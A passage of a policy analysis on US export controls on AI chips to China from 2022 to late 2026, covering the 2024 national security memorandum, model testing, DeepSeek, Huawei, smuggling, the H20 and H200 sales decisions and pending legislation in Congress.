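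The rule itself is better evidence. Nuclear weapons simulations mostly use 64-bit numbers, and the chip threshold was poorly suited to catching chips used for them. By Nvidia's published figures, the fastest H100 performs 67 trillion operations per second at 64 bits. Multiplying 67 by 64 gives a score of 4,288, below the limit of 4,800. The A100 scores 1,248 by the same method. Both chips needed a licence because of their speed on the shorter numbers that AI models use. The condition on fast links between chips also suggests that the rule was aimed at training large models. BIS dealt with weapons simulation more directly in its separate control on supercomputers, which it defined by their speed on 64-bit and 32-bit numbers.

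So the drafters had large AI models in mind in 2022, whatever they emphasised in public. *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, a summary of a later interview with Sullivan, describes a Situation Room exercise he organised that year on an AI race with China, in which the arrival of AGI was one possible outcome. The account is second-hand and the results are classified, but it fits what he has said about planning for a range of futures. As Buchanan remembers it, Matheny was asking at the time how many other technologies offered an opening like chips, and whether the staff could do the same for ten of them. He seems to have been looking for leverage over China in general. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* puts the fear of China reaching AGI first at the centre of the 2022 decision, which is more than this evidence supports. AGI was one of the outcomes that made a lead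 valuable, but none of these officials has said that the policy depended on it.

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) argued that the case for strict controls depends on superintelligence being close, and that AI progress had levelled off. The second claim was wrong, because AI kept improving quickly through 2026. The first is partly right. AI is worth keeping from an adversary even if it only helps with hacking, logistics and intelligence analysis, but the officials justified the high cost of the controls by saying that the next few years would matter most. That justification would be weaker if transformative AI took twenty years, because China would probably have its own advanced chips by then.

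### The memorandum of October 2024

The administration set out its view of frontier AI most fully in National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which Biden signed on 24 October 2024. He had ordered it a year earlier in executive order 14110, his main order on AI. The memorandum's "fundamental premise", according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), was that advances in frontier AI would soon have significant effects on national security and foreign policy.

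*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) attributes recent progress to better algorithms, more efficient hardware, heavy private investment and larger training datasets, and says these "show little sign of abating". It describes a "paradigm shift within the AI field" towards general-purpose models that need enormous computing power. Buchanan told CSIS that this description was aimed partly at the Pentagon, which had funded AI since the 1960s and could reasonably say it already used the technology. He wanted defence officials to see that a system built for one task, such as recognising vehicles in photographs, was a poor guide to what was coming.

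Sullivan presented the memorandum the same day to officers at the National Defense University. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he described continued progress as less certain than it appeared in the memorandum. Some experts had told him that AI would keep improving exponentially and could transform the world within the decade. Others thought it had reached a plateau or soon would, and that applying existing systems would matter most. He said the government had to be ready for both. His larger worry was that America would build the best models but still lose its advantage because a rival put AI to military use sooner.

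**Testing.** Biden made the AI Safety Institute, a small office in the Commerce Department's standards agency, the main point of contact between the government and AI developers. Within 180 days it was to seek tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The tests would measure whether a model could:

- help with offensive cyber operations;
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons;
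- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously;
- automate the creation of other models with these abilities.

The Energy Department would test for nuclear risks, and the National Security Agency would develop a way to run rapid classified tests of how much a model could help with cyberattacks. Because these agencies had secrets that a company could not see, such as weapons design information, they could check for dangers that the company's own staff might not recognise.

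The memorandum gave intelligence officials 90 days to recommend better ways to track foreign threats to American AI companies and chipmakers. They had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and the most likely ways a foreign state could disrupt or compromise them. It also told officials who review foreign investment to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training techniques or other secrets. Sullivan promised more staff and money for the work, and said agencies would pass timely warnings to the companies. Chip controls do little against the theft of a finished model, because the thief doesn't need the chips used to train it.

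**Visas and computing sites.** Biden told the State, Defense and Homeland Security departments to use every available legal power to bring AI and chip experts to the United States quickly. He also gave Sullivan 90 days to convene the agencies about faster visa processing. The White House chief of staff's office was to speed up permits for data centres, power stations and transmission lines. Buchanan, who worked on this, told CSIS that he was worried about electricity, because the country had gone about 25 years without a large rise in demand and was out of practice at building for one. He was not really worried about America's supply of money, chips or data.

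The memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI, and gave the group 210 days to recommend changes to the procurement rules. The changes were meant to make bidding easier for companies with no experience of government contracts, and to let agencies share AI systems, because general-purpose models are expensive to train and run.

Biden signed the memorandum with 88 days left in office, so its 90-day deadlines fell two days after Trump's inauguration. The deadline for testing two models fell in April 2025. If Biden wanted a permanent programme, he would have done better to start it a year earlier, although officials told reporters in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024) that agreeing the text had taken about a year.

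### Limits on the government's own use

The White House published a companion document with the memorandum, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security. It prohibited some uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to:

- remove human involvement from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons;
- track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights;
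- infer a person's religion or political identity from biometric data alone;
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status.

The framework allowed a second group of uses, called "high-impact," under certain conditions. These included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist. An agency first had to test the system, assess its risks and benefits, and arrange for trained people to oversee it. The agency's chief AI officer could waive some of these requirements.

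These rules bound only the agencies, and AI companies could refuse any test. The memorandum made even the two-model target "subject to private sector cooperation". If the AI Safety Institute found a dangerous ability, it could tell the developer and recommend a remedy, but it could not delay a release. Buchanan presented this as a strength, telling CSIS in December 2024 that the arrangement was "totally non-regulatory" and that OpenAI and Anthropic had joined because the institute had expertise they lacked, particularly where AI and biology overlap. Both companies were already giving the institute models before release, so the voluntary system was working with willing companies. But a company with something to hide or a deadline to meet is the most likely to refuse, and only Congress could have made the tests compulsory.

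People who wanted faster adoption had the opposite complaint, that the testing and paperwork would slow down agencies already slower than their rivals. Sullivan answered by comparing the rules to safety standards on the early railways, which allowed trains to run faster. The comparison works for standards that make people trust a system enough to use it, but less well for an assessment that an analyst has to complete before trying a new tool. Still, the framework can't explain most of the delay. When Labenz said in 2025 that White House staff had to go home to use ChatGPT or similar tools, Sullivan acknowledged the problem and blamed a slow official culture and legal obstacles, particularly on classified networks, which all existed long before October 2024.

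Trump revoked executive order 14110 on his first day back in office but kept Biden's AI memorandum, NSM-25, for more than a year. In June 2025 his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Chhabra, who disagreed with the new administration on chip exports, praised its focus on getting the government to use AI. On 5 June 2026 Trump replaced NSM-25 with his own memorandum, NSPM-11.

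### Talking to China while denying it chips

Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023 and agreed to hold talks on AI risk. Delegations from the two countries met in Geneva the following May. Chhabra led the American side with Seth Center of the State Department. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their AI industry. Sullivan called the meeting "candid and constructive". The two governments did not hold a second round before Biden left office.

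Biden and Xi did reach one agreement. In Lima in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Biden had imposed a similar limit on his own agencies through the governance framework three weeks earlier. The Lima statement had no means of verification, and neither leader had shown any wish to hand that decision to a machine. Neither side gave up much, but the statement showed that Beijing would agree to something on AI risk two years into the chip controls.

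Labenz put a harder objection to Sullivan. After the United States cut off Japan's oil in 1941, Japan's leaders decided to attack while they still had fuel. American officials now describe compute as the new oil, and Chinese leaders might conclude that they too have limited time to act.

Sullivan told The Cognitive Revolution that people who argue the controls could force China into war also tend to say the controls don't work, and that Beijing largely believes it will make its own good chips. He said he had seen no sign that China's leaders felt forced into war. He also thought that withholding the most advanced chips and tools was far milder than cutting off a country's oil, and noted that China restricts exports too, including rare earth magnets.

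His point about inconsistency doesn't answer Labenz, who said he expected the controls to work in the short term. The difference in severity is a much better answer. Without oil, Japan's navy would have stopped moving, whereas China's armed forces can operate without Nvidia's latest processor. But this answer gets weaker as AI gets more powerful. Sullivan described very powerful AI as a transformative national security technology that America should not share. If Chinese leaders came to see it as equally important and thought they were about to lose the race for it, the comparison with 1941 would be closer. For now the evidence favours Sullivan, since China has responded with complaints, export controls of its own and heavy spending on chips.

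Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks the controls had a different drawback. In his 2026 conversation with McGuire, he argued that Washington had to choose in 2022 between trying to stop China from getting advanced AI and working with China to keep the technology from terrorists and rogue states. By choosing the first, he said, it gave Beijing little reason to help with the second. He had recently visited China and found serious debate there about controlling AI models.

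McGuire replied that officials had considered joint management and rejected it as much riskier than an American lead. They believed that Beijing saw arms control as a trick the United States had used to defeat the Soviet Union, and that China would take the technology without keeping its commitments. But he also told the Council on Foreign Relations that Washington and Moscow had quietly cooperated during their rivalry on locks to prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and he hoped for something similar on AI. The chip controls made a broad partnership with China less likely, though officials doubted that one was available. Narrower cooperation was still possible, because it needs only a shared fear of accidents or theft. In his last days in office, Sullivan told Axios that Trump should try to work with Xi on a global framework for AI, as earlier governments had done for nuclear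 weapons.

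## Whether the chip controls worked

Sullivan's staff expected the controls to leave China short of compute during the years when AI improved fastest. Two groups of critics say the controls failed. Nvidia, David Sacks and some economists think the rules went too far and handed the Chinese market to Huawei. Others, including people who helped write the rules, think the rules were too weak and came too late. Both groups often cite the Chinese company DeepSeek.

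### Chinese AI models

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model close to the best American ones. In its technical report, the company said it had trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. It reported that training took 2.79 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek later said it had spent another $294,000 turning V3 into R1, a model that reasons through problems step by step. These figures leave out earlier research, failed experiments, salaries and the price of the chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation.

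Even so, V3 took little computing to train. Meta had used about 31 million chip-hours, eleven times as many, on the largest version of Llama 3.1, and V3 did better on most tests. Critics who think the controls went too far say that Chinese engineers learned to be efficient because chips were scarce. The H800's slow link, the purpose of the 2022 restriction, was a modest handicap. DeepSeek set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units, about 15 per cent, to manage the traffic between chips.

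The other critics point out that Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success with them is weak evidence of how it would have done if the 2022 rule had covered them. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* criticises the rule for this gap, arguing that BIS relied too much on link speed and underestimated what a developer could do with large numbers of weaker chips. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies could use them on far more hardware than DeepSeek had.

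Chinese developers say they are short of chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's December 2025 paper on its V3.2 model attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to a smaller training budget. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its compute to research. These statements are fairly good evidence, because a company looking for customers and investors gains little by making them.

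Measurements of the gap between Chinese and American models give less support to either side. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a lag that ranged from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro later that year and put it about eight months behind. So the gap has neither closed nor clearly widened. Brookings takes the popularity of DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models as a sign that the controls have limited effect. Chhabra instead asks where China would be without them. In *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, his 2025 testimony to a Senate subcommittee for Anthropic, he said the controls had "meaningfully constrained" Chinese AI.

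His comparison is the right one, but nobody can observe it. The gap also depends on things the controls don't restrict, such as distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. Chhabra himself says Chinese laboratories use distillation to make up for their lack of compute. And a lag in months between the best models doesn't measure how many copies each country can run, which matters more as companies use large teams of AI agents.

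The officials expected the effects to grow over time, so a better test is still to come. The H800s that Chinese companies bought in 2023 are ageing, and American laboratories have moved to chips that China has never been able to buy legally. If the controls work as intended, the gap should widen. If it stays at seven or eight months while the difference in compute grows, the "exponential" argument of 2022 was mistaken.

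### China's own chip industry

China had started building its own chip industry long before the ban, which the Treasury had warned would only speed up that effort. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, and added a second of 204 billion in 2019. Its Made in China 2025 plan, from 2015, aimed to supply 70 per cent of the country's chip needs domestically by 2025. Progress was slow. The research firm IC Insights estimated that factories in China, including foreign-owned ones, supplied 16.7 per cent of the country's chip market in 2021.

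Even the best-known sign of Chinese progress, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone of 2023, drew on technology that China had before October 2022. CSIS calls the phone the most dramatic demonstration that China could work around the thresholds, because the Chinese chipmaker SMIC had made its processor at 7 nanometres. Analysts had already found a 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in July 2022.

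The controls did change who bought Chinese chips. Alibaba and Tencent had preferred Nvidia, and the ban turned them into potential customers for Huawei. Beijing also added a third chip fund in 2024, of 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two combined. The Treasury's supporters have a good case here, since a company with guaranteed customers can pay for better designs and software. Brookings says that GLM-5, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu, relies entirely on domestic chips and codes about as well as American models.

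Estimates of Huawei's output vary widely. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS under Trump, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. SemiAnalysis expected about 805,000. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading 910C chips in 2026, roughly twice as many as in 2025. The Financial Times reported in 2026 that Huawei expected about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips that year, up from $7.5 billion. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $51 billion in one quarter in late 2025.

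Much of the difference may come from chips that Huawei did not make in China. Government officials told CSIS's Gregory Allen that TSMC had produced more than two million processor dies, the pieces of silicon inside a finished chip, that Huawei obtained through front companies. SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million. A 910C uses two dies, so this stock was enough for a million or more chips before losses in assembly. Huawei could have supplied all its 910C sales in 2025 without using any dies made in China. The diversion was a serious failure of enforcement, and it also makes Huawei's 2025 sales poor evidence that the controls had sped up Chinese manufacturing.

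Chhabra told the Senate that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that the American side produced more of them, "likely by two orders of magnitude". Together, those figures would give the American side about 400 times as much new computing power. McGuire calculated for the Council on Foreign Relations the same month that Huawei's total output in 2025 was 5 per cent of Nvidia's, a 20-fold gap. He expected that share to fall to 2 per cent by 2027. His figure fits the estimates above much better, and Chhabra's count of chips looks far too high.

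Huawei's own plans support McGuire's view of the trend. The 910C scores about 12,000 on the measure in the 2023 rule. Its 2026 successor, the 950PR, scores about 8,000, based on the speeds Huawei has announced. Huawei may have chosen a cheaper chip that it can make in larger numbers, but a company catching up with Nvidia would not normally release a chip slower than its last.

Sales of chipmaking tools in China are the best evidence for critics who think the controls came too late. The industry association SEMI reports that these sales rose from $28 billion in 2022 to almost $50 billion in 2024. Chhabra concedes that the Biden administration's work with allies "did not go far enough or quickly enough to prevent stockpiling". Those machines will keep making chips for years. The Treasury's prediction will look right if SMIC can keep raising its output of advanced chips after the machines wear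 out, and if Chinese companies learn to make enough high-bandwidth memory. By the end of 2026, China had more money and more customers for its chips, but far fewer chips than it needed.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang long denied that anyone was diverting the company's most advanced chips to China. On 3 December 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee that people were smuggling computers containing them. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) describes this as his first public admission. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), he blamed a supply chain too complicated to track and said Nvidia had never knowingly diverted anything.

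Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed after it seemed unwilling to let inspectors look at all the boxes, but that Nvidia had found no proof that it smuggled chips. NPR reports that the ban began in June 2025 and that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. The Justice Department is investigating.

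Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't establish its scale. In June 2025 CNAS, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is more than xAI had installed in Memphis that year, though the smuggled chips were spread among many buyers. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance and Tencent each ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including the H20, which they could buy legally. If both estimates are about right, more chips entered China legally under the 2023 rule than through smuggling, though most of the legal ones were much weaker for training.

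Prosecutors have brought larger cases since then. In December 2025 the Justice Department said it had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. In March 2026 it charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro in connection with $2.5 billion of server sales to a company in South-East Asia, alleging that many of the servers went on to China. More prosecutions could mean more smuggling or better policing, so they can't show whether smuggling is rising or falling overall.

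Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* calls remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that cannot import the hardware. The diffusion framework would have limited such rentals. When the Trump administration stopped enforcing it, some exporters became unsure whether the 2023 licence requirement still covered Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did (Crowell & Moring, 2026). Quartz (2026) reported that the doubt had mattered for Chinese AI companies with operations in places such as Malaysia. The guidance covered chips that Chinese companies bought but did not stop them from renting chips owned by others.

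People who think the controls went too far see this as proof that a ban on a product that fits in a suitcase will always be evaded. Supporters answer that the ban still raises prices and makes the largest training sites hard to build, even when some chips get through, and that the US government has hardly tried to enforce it. Judging by the numbers so far, smuggling has weakened the controls without defeating them. A count of where exported chips are now would narrow CNAS's range, and Congress is considering whether to require one.

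### Whether the answer depends on timing

Suppose China needs eight years to make AI chips as good and as plentiful as America's, and buying from Nvidia would delay it by another two. If transformative AI arrives in three years, the delay won't matter, and the chips Nvidia sold will have helped China compete for it. If transformative AI is fifteen years away, China will have its own chips by then whatever Washington does, so America might as well sell to China, spend the revenue on research and keep Chinese developers using American software for as long as it can.

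Sullivan and Tal Feldman made a version of this argument in *Foreign Affairs* in January 2026. According to Brookings, they ask whether AI will accelerate towards superintelligence or level off for a long time. If superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, they would tighten controls on every layer of the supply chain "to the limits of enforceability". AI is still improving quickly at the end of 2026, so that reasoning favours denying China the technology.

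Washington can also correct a mistaken ban more easily than a mistaken sale. It can lift a ban next year, but it can't take back chips already sold, which may stay useful for five years or more. So uncertainty about timing is a reason to wait before allowing sales. Sacks's side can reply that lost customers are hard to recover too, because once Chinese programmers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips, they have little reason to switch back. That loss is real, but for a government that takes short timelines seriously, it matters less than selling chips it can't take back.

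Whether the controls make sense doesn't depend only on how fast AI improves. Estevez's military case for them holds even if progress is slow. The case for selling chips to China under long timelines also assumes that China would then build fewer of its own. Trump's decisions on the H20 and H200 tested that assumption.

### The H20 and H200 decisions

Trump at first went further than Biden. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip designed to fit under Biden's limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion. In July, after Huang had lobbied the president, the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with 25 per cent of the revenue going to the government.

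The H200 was a much bigger concession. It has the same arithmetic speed as the fastest H100 and more memory. Its processing score is nearly seven times the H20's and more than three times the level at which Biden's rule required a full licence. A rule effective from 15 January 2026 replaced the presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review. According to Baker McKenzie, the conditions include proof of sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there, and checks on customers and remote users. Brookings adds that exports to China could not exceed half the amount sold to American customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips stayed off limits.

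Nvidia and Sacks argued that China would get chips from someone, and that it was better for Nvidia to earn the money than Huawei. They said America could keep Chinese developers dependent on its technology, without giving up its lead, by selling them a chip a generation behind its best. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said the aim of selling the H20 was to get the Chinese "addicted" to American hardware. The Treasury had made a similar argument under Biden, though Yellen had wanted dependence as leverage and the Trump administration talked more about market share.

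The former Biden officials were appalled. "We are literally handing away our advantage," Sullivan told the New York Times. Six days before the announcement, Chhabra had warned the Senate subcommittee against selling H200-class chips and compared relaxing the controls to letting China into the World Trade Organization. He said the only addiction Beijing would accept was other countries' addiction to Chinese products. Khan, at the Institute for Progress, argued that such sales would shrink America's lead in total computing power, its clearest advantage. Buchanan had said that a lead in compute only provides extra time, and on that view Trump was giving some of it up.

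China's response undermined the case for sales. Its regulators had already questioned Nvidia about supposed security flaws in the H20 and discouraged companies from buying it. Within days of the H200 announcement, Sacks himself told Bloomberg that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. Beijing later approved some imports on conditions meant to protect its own industry, but Brookings reported in late February that no chips had yet changed hands. Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026.

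The Chinese government limited chip purchases to protect Huawei even when Washington was willing to sell, as NSC officials had predicted in 2022. The Treasury's leverage therefore looks smaller than its supporters hoped, and the H200 decision probably did less for Chinese AI than Sullivan feared. But Chinese companies wanted the chips more than their government did, and a few large approvals from Beijing could still have changed these conclusions.

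### The law in December 2026

In November 2026 the Trump administration tightened the controls again with a rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) announced the rule and said it was written by the National Security Council and the Treasury, which had led the opposition to the chip controls four years earlier. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

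The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips anywhere if they know that the data centre will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. BIS defines "significant" as more than 12 million points of total processing performance, counting linked data centres together, or about 760 of the fastest H100s. A Chinese company renting just under the limit could repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3 in about five months, though by late 2026 that was a small model by the standards of the leading laboratories.

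Data centres that already provide more than this to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there. All five were in the middle tier of Biden's worldwide diffusion framework. The rule formally abolished most of that framework, including the controls on model weights, but brought part of it back for the countries Trump considered most likely to leak chips.

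The rule regulates renting indirectly, through the export and transfer of the chips. Congress would have to grant a more direct power. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, but it had not become law by early December. The act would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled chips over the internet, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains.

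Three other bills were closer to passing. Congressional leaders planned to attach them to the annual defence act, and on 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes the versions under negotiation:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
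- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's equipment in China, after giving allies 150 days to align their own rules.

The MATCH Act addresses the servicing gap left by the 2023 agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, although negotiators had already softened the bill from a ban to a licence requirement. The Chip Security Act could produce the count of exported chips that the smuggling debate lacks, but it would take time. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the March version allowed a year before requiring any chip tracking and called for "periodic" audits without specifying that they be unannounced.

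China's embassy had condemned the plan in July, and its spokesman accused Washington of "weaponising" trade and technology (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). For the chip companies, the larger change would be to the president's power to loosen the controls. Biden's chip controls were regulations, so Trump could loosen them for the H200 without asking Congress. If the AI Overwatch Act passes, he will not be able to do the same for Blackwell until the ban expires.
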